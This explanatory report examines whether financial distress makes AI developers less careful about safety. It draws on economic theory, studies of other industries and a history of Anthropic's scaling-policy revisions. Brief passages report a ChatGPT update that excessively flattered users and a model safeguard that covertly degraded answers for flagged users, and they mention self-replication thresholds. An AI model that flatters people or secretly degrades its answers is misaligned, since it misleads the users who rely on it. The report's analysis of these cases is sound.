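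OpenAI was not the only cause. Nvidia fell 7.81% after a report that it would miss the deadline for filing its quarterly accounts. A day earlier, senators had questioned its chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips that may have been diverted from their intended buyers. New figures also showed that American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add about 85,000. Xinhua's headline attributed the fall to OpenAI's revenue, while The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026) attributed it to Nvidia. One day's prices don't show how much each piece of news contributed.

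Most shares outside technology rose that day, including those of homebuilders and retailers, according to AP's *Nvidia and other AI stocks drag down Wall Street* (2026). Investors were therefore worried mainly about AI rather than the whole economy. Anthropic's shares barely moved, and Forlini reports that they were still 45% above their offer price. If investors had decided that AI had stopped improving, they would presumably have sold Anthropic too. The day's prices fit better with a belief that OpenAI might buy less from its suppliers and that Nvidia had problems of its own.

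Falling share prices can still do damage when investors are wrong about the technology. If Oracle's shares fall because investors doubt that OpenAI will pay, lenders may charge Oracle more to finance the data centers it is building for OpenAI. A private developer trying to sell shares, as OpenAI was that week, has to sell a larger stake to raise the same amount. A fall in the market can therefore help cause the funding shortage that investors feared.

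Share prices are a very poor test of whether AI has reached a plateau. Nvidia lost more than half its value in 2018 and again in 2022, and ChatGPT came out in November 2022, soon after the second fall. A high share price doesn't rule out a plateau either. Nvidia became the first company worth $5 trillion in October 2025, the same month Cahn wrote that model progress had tapered off. Repeated tests of the models themselves would be much better evidence. If the length of task that models can complete stopped growing for a year, at several developers and despite larger training runs, that would be a reason to believe in a plateau even if share prices were at a record high.

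## Whether companies near bankruptcy take more risks: theory and other industries

OpenAI was still far from bankruptcy after it had difficulty raising money in the autumn of 2026, but a longer funding stall could bring it much closer. Economists have two main theories about how a company behaves as it runs out of money. One predicts that it will gamble, and the other that it will invest too little, both in new products and in making them safe.

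### Gambling with the lenders' money

Suppose an AI developer can either finish testing a model before releasing it or rush the release. If it finishes testing, the company will be worth 90 for certain. If it rushes, the company has an equal chance of being worth 150 if the release goes well or 10 if it goes badly, which averages 80. If the company has no debt, its owners therefore prefer to finish testing.

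Debt changes their choice because lenders bear part of the loss if the release goes badly and get none of the extra gain if it goes well. The table shows what each side receives on average.

| Debt | Owners, cautious release | Owners, rushed release | Lenders, cautious release | Lenders, rushed release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 80 | – | – |
| 30 | 60 | 60 | 30 | 20 |
| 60 | 30 | 45 | 60 | 35 |
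| 100 | 0 | 25 | 90 | 55 |

The owners switch to the rushed release once the debt passes 30. If they owe 100, caution leaves them with nothing, while rushing gives them an even chance of keeping 50. Their average gain is 25, and the lenders' average loss is 35. Economists call this risk-shifting. Michael Jensen and William Meckling gave the classic account in a 1976 paper. According to the lecture notes *Agency Models of Capital Structure*, the paper has one model of how selling shares distorts a company's decisions and another of how borrowing does.

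The closer the two options are in value, the less debt it takes to change the owners' choice. If the cautious release were worth 82 instead of 90, the owners would switch at a debt of 14.

Anthropic and OpenAI probably don't have much reason to gamble in this way yet. Debt encourages such a gamble only if a bad outcome would leave the company unable to repay. Investors valued each company at about $1 trillion or more in 2026, so if a failed release cost either one $50 billion, its owners would bear nearly all the loss. Either company would have a much stronger reason to gamble if its value had fallen by 90% while its compute bills stayed the same. Compute commitments work like debt here, because the suppliers would share the loss if the gamble failed.

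The table also counts only gains and losses to owners and lenders. Suppose the rushed release has a one-in-ten chance of causing 300 of harm to outsiders, or 30 on average. Counting that harm, rushing is worth 50 and waiting is worth 90. Owners with no debt still make the right choice, but only because waiting is also worth more to them. If waiting lost the company some customers and the cautious release were worth 75, they would rush, because rushing is worth 80 to them, even though it is worth only 50 once the harm to outsiders is counted.

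### Why lenders may hold a company back

Lenders can see the danger too. If the developer owes 60, the lenders lose 25 on average when it rushes, so they could offer the owners 20 to wait. The owners would then end up with 50 instead of 45, and the lenders with 40 instead of 35. More commonly, lenders write conditions called covenants into the loan, such as a limit on further borrowing. If the company breaks one, the lenders can demand repayment or a say in how it is run.

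This only works if lenders can tell whether a company is being careful. The investors who lent against Anthropic's chips can count the chips and notice a missed payment, but would find it much harder to judge whether a safety test was thorough. They also have little reason to care about harm that would not affect their repayment.

*Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that after companies broke loan covenants, creditors' pressure to cut costs made workplaces more dangerous for ordinary employees. Earlier research had mostly found benefits from lenders' monitoring. Both findings could be correct, since a lender who wants to be repaid may stop a company from taking an expensive gamble and also press it to cut its training budget.

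Debt can also stop a company from making worthwhile investments, a problem that Stewart Myers described in 1977 and that is known as debt overhang. Suppose the developer owes 100 but is worth only 90. Spending another 10 would raise its value to 105, but 10 of the extra 15 would go to the existing lenders, leaving 5 for whoever provided the money. Nobody would invest 10 to get back 5, even though the spending would create more value than it cost.

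Debt overhang delays the next model if the 10 would have paid for a training run, and reduces testing if it would have paid for that instead. A developer in trouble might well start fewer projects and rush the ones already under way, so the two theories don't necessarily conflict. Safety work seems especially likely to suffer, because a new model can bring in revenue within months, while careful testing mostly prevents losses that may never happen.

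### Harm a company could not pay for

A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages that a court could award. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) works out how this affects the care a company takes. In its example, someone with $30,000 treats an accident that causes $100,000 of liability like one that causes $30,000, because $30,000 is the most they can lose.

Suppose a precaution costs $2,000 and cuts the chance of the $100,000 accident from 10% to 5%. On average it prevents $5,000 of harm, so it is worth taking. But it saves the person with $30,000 only $1,500, so they don't take it.

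That calculation assumes strict liability, under which people pay for the harm they cause however careful they were. Under a negligence rule, they pay only if they took too little care. If courts treat the $2,000 precaution as sufficient care, taking it eliminates the entire $3,000 expected payment, so the person with $30,000 now has a reason to take it. With these numbers, people need more than $40,000 to have enough incentive under strict liability, but only more than $20,000 under a negligence rule.

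The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act draft sounds closer to strict liability than to negligence. Courts would not have to decide what careful AI development looks like, which would be hard in such a new field. But a developer with few assets left would have less reason to be careful than it would under a negligence rule.

Another weakness of a negligence rule is that a careful company doesn't pay for the accidents that still happen, so it may do too much of something dangerous. Shavell saw the same problem when a company has too few assets to cover the damage it could cause. An electric utility worth $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage, because the utility could lose no more than $100 million.

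*When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* discusses models with the opposite result, in which a company with too few assets is too careful. This can happen because money spent on precautions is no longer there for victims to claim, so the owners bear only part of the cost. But the paper argues that it cannot happen when precautions only reduce the size of the harm. A developer's emergency shutdown procedure would mainly be a precaution of that kind.

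### Testing developers against a $20 billion bill

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked whether AI developers could pay $20 billion in damages. That figure is roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for a single company, not an estimate of the harm AI might cause.

Trout thought that Google and Meta could almost certainly pay, but that most startups were likely to be judgment-proof. The table applies the same test to finances from late 2026.

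| Developer | Trout's assessment in 2025 | Position in late 2026 | Effect of a $20 billion bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Net assets in the hundreds of billions; almost certainly able to pay | Still has its advertising profits | Easily affordable |
| Anthropic | About $2 billion of annualized revenue; probably unable to pay unless investors helped | About $264 billion of cash, investments and credit after its share sale | Uses up about 8% of that money |
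| OpenAI | Short of cash; might raise more or face a rush of investors selling | A reported $130 billion on its balance sheet | Uses up about 15%, or five months of expected cash burn |
| xAI | Helped by Elon Musk's wealth and its own computing equipment | Part of SpaceX, which arranged $32 billion of debt for chips in November | Depends on how much SpaceX would pay |

Anthropic and OpenAI could both pay $20 billion in late 2026, so Trout's test no longer suggests that either is judgment-proof. Paying $100 billion would leave OpenAI with about $30 billion, enough for eight months at its expected rate of cash burn. Neither company could pay $300 billion from the money it had available. They might be able to sell shares to cover the rest, but investors could be reluctant after a disaster of that size.

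The answer could also change quickly. If a plateau halved Anthropic's sales from October 2026, as in the earlier example, the company would still have about $112 billion two years later. After a third year it would have about $13 billion and would fail the test. A lawsuit can easily take that long, so a company might be able to pay when the harm occurred but not when the court ruled.

Even that overstates what victims would receive, because they would have to share the remaining money with other creditors. Suppose a bankrupt developer had $50 billion left and owed $180 billion to suppliers for broken contracts and $20 billion to victims. If all the claims ranked equally, victims would get $5 billion, a quarter of what they were owed. Large compute commitments can therefore reduce victims' compensation. Selling the chips might not help, because the developer may not own them. In Anthropic's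 chip lease, for example, a separate company owns the racks.

Trout had previously argued that judgment-proofness was the main distortion in the AI industry, but he changed his mind after doing the test. The standard theory assumes that owners care only about the assets they have now, and ignores the future profits they would lose in a bankruptcy. Trout thinks neither Sam Altman nor Elon Musk would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident.

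That is only Trout's intuition, but Anthropic's recent history is a rough test of it. The company's financial resources have grown by far more than $80 billion since 2025. If it hasn't become noticeably more careful, that would support Trout, though its models and competitors have also changed a lot.

Trout thinks the race for market share is a more serious problem. Developers have a commercial reason to fix faults that annoy customers, such as false answers, but gain little advantage from working to prevent a rare catastrophe. He also argues that startups worry more about falling behind than about being sued. If a developer could lose its funding in 2027 because a model is late, its managers may give little thought to a disaster that might happen in 2030.

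### What insurers could and couldn't cover

Companies that could cause more harm than they can pay for often have little reason to buy liability insurance. If the person with $30,000 in Shavell's example insured against the full $100,000, seven-tenths of the premium would cover losses they would never have paid. Governments can respond by requiring insurance or a minimum level of assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such rules can keep out some companies that ought to operate but have few assets. Compulsory insurance tends to encourage care if insurers can observe how careful a company is. If they can't, it may make the company less careful, because the insurer pays for its accidents.

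According to Trout, insurance brokers expect existing policies to cover most of the small AI failures seen so far, such as false answers and copyright violations, though more insurers are adding exclusions for AI. Catastrophes are mostly uninsured. Standard policies exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure, and they cap the payout on any one claim.

Trout wants to require a few large developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a single specialized insurer that they own together. The insurer would pay for accidents at any of them, so it would have good reason to inspect their work and fund safety research that no developer would pay for alone. Trout has a professional interest because he works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, although the company did not fund the research.

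The plan would cover only a limited amount of harm. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed the capacity of any single insurer, and potentially of "the insurance industry in the aggregate". The warning is believable given Trout's figures, which put the combined surplus of American property and casualty insurers at about $1.1 trillion. They need that surplus for hurricanes, car crashes and everything else they cover.

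An insurer that covered only the first $20 billion could still insist on better testing, which might also prevent larger disasters. But victims of a $500 billion disaster would have to rely on the developer or the government for the rest. Trout has proposed elsewhere that governments insure risks too large for private insurers and charge developers according to the risk they pose.

### Airline profits and accidents

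Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, tested whether airlines became less safe when they made less money. She studied 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986, comparing each year's accidents with the previous year's profits so that the cost of an accident could not explain low profits. She also adjusted for flight length, experience, foreign routes and general improvements in safety.

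Rose estimated that when an airline's operating margin was 7.6 percentage points higher, its expected accident rate was 7.4% lower. For a typical airline in the 1980s, that meant a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. The estimate was fairly uncertain, but the effect was larger and clearer when Rose compared each airline with its own average. That comparison makes it less likely that the result came from some airlines having managers who were bad at both safety and making money.

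The effect seemed strongest at smaller airlines, and Rose found no clear effect on accidents at the largest ones. She suggested that large airlines might find it easier to raise money, or that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) might supervise them more closely. Earlier studies found little connection between finances and accidents, but they used much less data.

BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* describes a later study with a different result. Peter Madsen examined 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that they were safest when their financial results were much better or much worse than in the recent past. Each 10% deviation from an airline's profit goal was associated with a 7% lower chance of an accident, so the most dangerous airlines were those close to their goals. Madsen did not think managers were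 consciously cutting safety to hit a target.

Rose and Madsen studied different periods and asked different questions, so his results don't refute hers. But his results are evidence against the idea that safety gets steadily worse as a company gets poorer.

### Injuries and recalls at indebted companies

Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, studied injury records from American workplaces between 2002 and 2009. When a company's debt rose by one standard deviation relative to its assets, injuries the following year were 5.6% higher than average, and injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day were 6.5% higher. These effects were larger than existing estimates of how much a fine from a government safety inspector reduces injuries.

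Companies with more debt may differ in other ways, so Cohn and Wardlaw also studied three events that suddenly changed some companies' cash flow: a 2004 tax break for bringing foreign profits home, the 2007–2008 financial crisis, and large swings in oil prices. They compared affected workplaces with similar ones elsewhere. A one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow reduced injuries by roughly 8% to 12%, and the effect tended to be stronger at companies with more debt.

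None of these events was a true experiment, because companies were not randomly chosen to gain or lose money. The ordinary relationship between cash flow and injuries also disappeared when Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself over time. But three unrelated events gave broadly the same result, which would be unlikely if money had no effect.

They discuss an apparently contrary 2003 study by Filer and Golbe, which found that companies with more debt committed fewer safety violations. That study had a small sample and counted violations rather than injuries, and a company can make cuts that endanger workers without breaking a rule. They also cite a 1997 study by Dionne and others, which found that debt affected airline accidents only at carriers that owed more than their assets were worth. Risk-shifting predicts roughly this pattern, since owners have the most to gain from a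 gamble when their stake is worth almost nothing.

Product recalls are more like a faulty AI release, because customers rather than workers bear the risk. Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017), in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, found that companies with more debt or a higher risk of financial distress were more likely to recall a product, and that their recalls were more frequent and more severe. The researchers used two events that reduced cash flow across whole industries to check that the financial trouble came before the recalls.

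*Debt enforcement, financial leverage, and product failures*, a later comparison of China and the United States, takes Kini and colleagues' result as evidence that indebted companies invest too little. If that is right, the result supports debt overhang more than deliberate gambling. But recalls are an imperfect measure of safety. They happen only when someone notices a fault and acts on it, and a company short of cash may delay a recall it can't afford.

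### Oil wells and the companies that walk away

Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, provides the most direct evidence on judgment-proofness. Small drilling companies in Texas could pollute groundwater, go bankrupt and leave the state with the cleanup. A 2001 law required drillers to have insurance or a bond for damage beyond their own assets. The rule took effect for each company when its license came up for renewal, starting in March 2002 (*Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”*). Companies could not choose their renewal month, so Boomhower could compare those covered early with those covered later.

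Small drillers' environmental records improved substantially, and they produced less. Their violations of water protection rules fell noticeably, while large drillers' hardly changed, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019). Some of the improvement came from better practices, but the small drillers with the worst records also left the business, and most of their production moved to larger companies with better records. Boomhower calls such rules "an important regulatory tool in dangerous industries" in UC San Diego's *Assistant Professor Judd Boomhower on Environmental Damage Regulation*.

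A similar rule for AI, requiring developers to show that they could pay for a large accident, would probably slow the industry only slightly. The weakest developers might stop training frontier models and lose their customers to Google. That would be useful if Google were more careful, as large drillers were. But the rule would do little to limit how fast the remaining companies advanced.

Companies can also avoid liability by selling the assets that carry it. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) summarizes a study by Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman of hundreds of thousands of wells in four states. Owners are supposed to seal a well once it stops producing, which typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000. Five years after a sale, idle wells that had been sold were 5 percentage points less likely to have been sealed than idle wells that had not.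 Wells that large companies sold to small ones were about 9 points less likely to have been sealed than wells that large companies kept.

Some of those sales may have been efficient, because a small company with low costs can keep an old well running profitably. But a large company can also escape the cleanup bill by selling to a buyer that will probably go bankrupt before the cleanup is due. An AI developer could try something similar by licensing a risky model to a thinly funded startup, which would then face the lawsuits. Legislators could try to prevent this by keeping the original developer liable.

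### Booms can be dangerous too

More money does not always make a company safer. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) studied American metal mines using about three decades of world prices for 16 metals. A single mine has very little influence on those prices, so they are a good measure of changes in demand that the mine did not cause.

When the price of a mine's metal rose by 1%, injuries and illnesses per full-time worker rose by 0.15%. Violations of safety rules rose by 0.13%, and violations that inspectors blamed on negligence or willful misconduct rose by 0.05%. High prices made each hour of production more valuable, so training workers or slowing down for safety cost the mine more.

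Charles and colleagues then looked at mines whose parent company also owned mines producing other metals. When the price of one of those other metals rose, the parent had more money to share, but there was no new reason to rush production at the first mine, and injuries there fell. This supports Cohn and Wardlaw's finding that cash makes workplaces safer, but the study also shows that the rush to meet demand can affect safety more than cash does.

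The mining results seem especially relevant to AI in the first half of 2026, when Anthropic had plenty of cash and very fast-growing sales. Each month of extra testing could have cost it billions of dollars in revenue. A developer with weak sales would have less money for safety work but would also lose less by waiting. A rich developer in a boom is therefore not necessarily safer than a struggling one in a slump.

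Pressure to hit a financial target can be harmful too. Judson Caskey and Naim Bugra Ozel found that companies that just met or slightly beat analysts' profit forecasts had higher injury rates than companies that beat them comfortably or missed them completely, according to The Pump Handle, a public health blog. This resembles Madsen's result for airlines. Now that Anthropic is a public company, analysts will judge it every quarter too.

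Companies with plenty of money can still cut spending that safety depends on. Cohn and Wardlaw mention the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 workers. Investigators partly blamed a decision not to replace a worn valve because of pressure to save money. BP was one of the largest companies in the world and was not close to bankruptcy.

### How well the evidence carries over to AI

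Financial trouble would probably make ordinary failures at an AI developer somewhat more common. Several studies, using different methods, found that companies with less money or more debt had more accidents or injuries. A developer short of cash could test for fewer days or employ fewer people to monitor its models, and customers might not notice for months.

The evidence is much weaker for catastrophes. Suppose financial distress increased a developer's yearly chance of causing one from 1% to 1.1%, a proportional increase similar to those in the injury studies. To detect the difference reliably, researchers would need to follow more than 100,000 distressed developers and as many healthy ones for a year. Only a handful of frontier developers exist. The true chance could also be much lower or higher than 1%. An AI catastrophe might also have different causes from a workplace injury. For example,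 if it came from a fault that nobody yet knew how to detect, extra testing would not help much.

Rose and Boomhower both found little or no effect at large companies, but their findings may not apply to large AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Large airlines may have been safer partly because the FAA supervised them, and American AI developers don't yet have an equivalent regulator that can take an unsafe model out of use. Large drillers also had enough assets to pay for the damage they were likely to cause, whereas no AI company could pay for $10 trillion of harm caused by its models. A developer with $500 billion could pay a twentieth of that, so keeping it solvent would only partly restore its incentive to be careful.

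Harm from AI can also be harder to trace. Texas inspectors can find a leaking well and look up who operates it. If criminals used several companies' models to plan a cyberattack, a court might never establish which model made the attack possible. Even a developer with plenty of money might then pay nothing, so its finances would have little effect on how much it feared being sued.

Researchers could learn more from near misses, which are more common than disasters. Rose did this with airlines by studying incidents, hazardous events that did not lead to death, serious injury or major damage. At small airlines, each extra percentage point of operating margin was associated with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents, but large airlines reported more incidents when they were more profitable. International flights appeared to have almost no incidents, probably in part because airlines found it easier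 not to report them. Counts of AI incidents would have the same problem, because a developer under financial pressure might have more incidents but report fewer of them.

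## Cases of financial pressure on safety decisions at AI companies

There are too few frontier developers for a statistical study like Rose's of airlines, but outsiders can examine individual decisions. The best documented is Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause. The company published both the old and new policies, and the person who led the change has explained his reasons.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

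Anthropic (2023) published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, which sorted models into AI Safety Levels by how much damage they could do and listed the safeguards needed at each level. A model was level 3 if it could substantially raise the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, such as a biological attack, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself without human help. Anthropic would test its models every three months and after each fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that counts better training methods as well as more chips. If a model was about to reach a level whose safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would stop training it.

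When Anthropic announced the policy, it wrote that the system "implicitly requires" a temporary pause in such cases. The policy was more explicit and used the words "commit to pause the scaling". Anthropic also promised to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause". In practice, that meant having enough cash or flexible enough contracts to get through months without a new model. Customers would have kept access to existing models, so Anthropic would still have had some income. But it did not say how long a pause it would prepare for or how much money it would set aside.

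Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from October 2024, omits the company's 2023 promise about finances from its governance commitments. Anthropic instead said it would rehearse pauses and warn people inside the company that they might happen. Rehearsals are useful, but they cost much less than keeping money in reserve. Two years later, Anthropic had committed to pay $900.9 billion for compute, and such contracts make a pause expensive. Taking the 2023 promise seriously would have required smaller or more flexible contracts.

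Version 2.0 also made it easier to loosen the rules because of competitors, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, kept that exception. Version 3.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), made the larger change.

| Version | What Anthropic would do if its safeguards weren't ready | How competitors could affect this |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause training or delay release | Anthropic might loosen the rules in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state's reckless development |
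| 2.0 to 2.2, October 2024 to May 2025 | Use equally good temporary safeguards, or else pause training and withdraw or delete the model | Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor was passing a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Weigh the risks and benefits and publish its reasons | Anthropic would delay a highly capable model if it had a clear lead, or if its competitors all had strong safeguards that it did not yet match |

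Anthropic could hardly claim a clear lead in 2026, because OpenAI and Google were so close. The second condition is also hard to meet, because it fails if even one competitor is careless.

Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it made the original promise, according to the essay *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* (2026). Anthropic released version 3.0 on February 24, 2026, the same month it raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion.

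### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main argument in version 3.0 is that the danger depends on what all developers do. If one paused while the others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen, so dropping the promise to pause did not release it from a pause that was already due.

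In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons. It often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing these tests did not prove the risk was high, and laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Anthropic also thought that governments had acted slowly and that no company could provide some of the strongest safeguards alone. In a statement reported in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company blamed "heightened competition" and weak regulation.

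None of these explanations mentions a shortage of money. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, came closer in a personal account, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). Anthropic's leaders thought their models could well cross the next thresholds within two years. The old policy would then have required protection against attacks by governments. Karnofsky thought Anthropic could achieve this in time only by pausing, potentially for years, or by slowing down about as much. Declaring that a model had crossed the threshold could therefore be "extremely damaging to the company". He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models were still below it, though he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

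Karnofsky's account is unusually good evidence that commercial pressure can affect safety work, because he was there and the admission does not flatter his employer. However, he was defending a change he had led, and the account supports his argument that the old promise was distorting the company's judgment.

A developer that must stop for years if a model fails a test has a strong reason to decide that the model passed, especially when the evidence is ambiguous. This pressure affects the test result rather than what the company does about it. Removing the requirement to stop should make the developer assess the model more honestly, but it also lets the developer continue after finding that the danger is high.

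Karnofsky's account does not show that Anthropic feared bankruptcy. A pause of several years would badly damage even a company with no debt, because its customers would move to better models. The timing of the $30 billion investment is also weak evidence of financial pressure. Karnofsky wrote that he had been pushing for the policy change for about a year, so the investment probably didn't prompt it. Anthropic closed another round, for $65 billion, in May, so a policy change in any month that spring had a good chance of falling close to a funding round. However, a company that raises money this often always has investors to consider.

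### A partial defense and the critics' reply

Williams and Freund at first disliked Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause, but they came to view it more favorably. They wrote *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* for GovAI, an AI governance research group, though the views are their own. It compares three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused alone, but it would have lost its position. It could have kept the promise and used the exception for competitors when the time came, but it would have been tempted to understate how much risk its own models added. The third option, which they think was best, was to drop the promise openly and publish more about the dangers.

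Defenders of Anthropic's revised safety policy point out that the company did not weaken any safeguard it already had. It also added a public list of safety goals and regular Risk Reports, which cover some models it uses only internally. These defenders had never thought a pause likely, and traders in a prediction market seem to have agreed. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that the market probability of Anthropic ever pausing under the policy started at about a third and fell to about 2% as the company revised the policy.

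Williams and Freund still see a drawback. A company that paused would convincingly show that it thought the danger was serious, and a report that admits the danger while defending a release will not have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the extra openness. They suggest that Anthropic could have committed to a minimum safety headcount or budget. Such a commitment would be especially useful in a financial crisis, when managers look for spending they can cut without losing customers.

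Critics think Anthropic broke its word. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one person wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them "to a mast", like Ulysses. Another said people had made career decisions because of the promise. Karnofsky answered that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what, and that he had always expected large revisions. But he accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

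A third commenter was astonished that so few people had mentioned money. Dario Amodei stood to become a billionaire when Anthropic went public, and Karnofsky would benefit through his wife. This is a conflict of interest but not risk-shifting, because Anthropic's owners had an enormous and growing fortune to protect.

Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) discusses a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic had weakened its commitments because of competition. He thinks this account leaves a lot out but "doesn't seem wrong". The documents support competition as the explanation better than they support concern about solvency. The two overlap, though, because falling behind competitors would eventually cost Anthropic the revenue and investment it needs to pay for compute.

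### Refusing the Pentagon's terms

In the same month that it dropped the pause commitment, Anthropic turned down business over a different principle. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but the company would not allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk.

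According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, Anthropic lost a $200 million contract and told a court that billions of dollars of its 2026 revenue were at risk. Its dispute with the government was still unresolved in the autumn. Nolan reported that a district court ruled in August that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, but an appeals court upheld a supply-chain designation in September. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that, however the case ended, other customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

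Anthropic therefore kept one costly commitment and dropped another within days. It had the same amount of money both times, so its solvency can't explain the difference, though the likely losses can explain some of it. The lost contract was worth less than 1% of the $30 billion Anthropic had just raised, and the company could have survived losing even several billion dollars in sales. A pause could have lasted years and ended its position among the leading developers.

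*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* offers another explanation, that customers reward the safety decisions they can see. A commitment that brings in customers is easier to keep than one that only costs money. The refusal made headlines and probably strengthened Anthropic's reputation with businesses that wanted an AI company they could trust, but few customers would notice if it trained its next model with weaker safeguards than it had once promised. By late May investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion. The rise in value had many other causes, above all the growth in sales, and the company could not have known in February that the refusal would turn out so well.

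The essay gives another example of why visibility matters. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a hidden safeguard that worsened the model's answers to anyone flagged as using it to develop a rival frontier model. Outside researchers found a description of the safeguard in a 319-page document within hours, and about a day later Anthropic apologized and made the restriction visible. Outsiders can't react this quickly when a company makes a decision during training and doesn't publish it.

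Anthropic also limited access to its Claude Mythos model to about 200 vetted organizations, giving up some sales for safety. It could afford to lose those sales, and the scarcity may have made the model more attractive. These cases are evidence against the claim that Anthropic always puts revenue first, but they don't show what it would do if it were short of cash.

### What departing researchers complained about

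Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years of research at Anthropic and OpenAI. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quotes his warning that AI companies were racing "straight to self-improving superintelligence". According to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), he complained that the two companies cared more about beating each other than about acting responsibly. His complaint was about competition, and Anthropic had more than $100 billion in the bank.

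Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Coxon left Anthropic two months before he would have received any of his shares. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He is more credible because leaving meant giving up those shares. His case also suggests why other worried employees might stay quiet, at least until they receive their shares. That incentive is strongest when the company is doing well and its shares are very valuable.

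Anthropic's prospectus, published about seven weeks later, acknowledged that concern about catastrophic or existential risks from AI existed "within our organization".

Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, left Anthropic in February, shortly before the company released version 3.0. *The world is in peril* (Müller, 2026) reports that Sharma could not reconcile his work with his values. This could refer to commercial pressure or to many other things.

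David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). Robinson left at the end of a quarter in which OpenAI's revenue grew by nearly 50%, so its later sales slump cannot explain what he objected to. OpenAI depended on investors throughout, but his complaint about culture doesn't establish that this dependence caused the problems he saw.

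People who resign in public are also a small and unusual group. Employees who think their company handles safety well mostly stay, and those who leave quietly may have different complaints. Still, Coxon worked at both companies and described the same problem at each, so one bad manager or team is an unlikely explanation.

### OpenAI's products and its testers

Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's team for controlling superhuman AI, resigned in May 2024. He wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the compute the company had secured by mid-2023. Sam Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do.

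Money most directly affects safety research at a frontier developer through compute, since chips that run safety experiments can't serve customers or train the next product at the same time. Rich companies face this choice too, so although Leike's account shows that his team lost out in the competition for chips, it doesn't show that OpenAI was close to running out of cash.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively, and began withdrawing it within days. According to the company's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because users in trials liked it. The company later called this the wrong decision. It had announced a $40 billion funding round less than a month before the release, so it was not desperate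 for money.

Neither case involves a written revenue target, and both could be explained by a desire to release popular products quickly, which almost any technology company might have, whether or not it needs outside money.

### Can Anthropic's Trust resist shareholders?

Anthropic set up its legal structure partly to resist this sort of pressure. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against a public mission, the responsible development of AI. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested in June that some investors might pay less for the shares because of this structure. Anthropic still completed the largest public offering on record.

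Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect some of the company's directors and have no financial stake in it. Directors chosen by the Trust became a majority of the board for the first time in April 2026. Under version 3.0, the board and the Trust must both approve any decision to go ahead that relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models would create the danger anyway. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a later revision also lets the Trust demand outside reviews of the company's Risk Reports and approve the reviewers.

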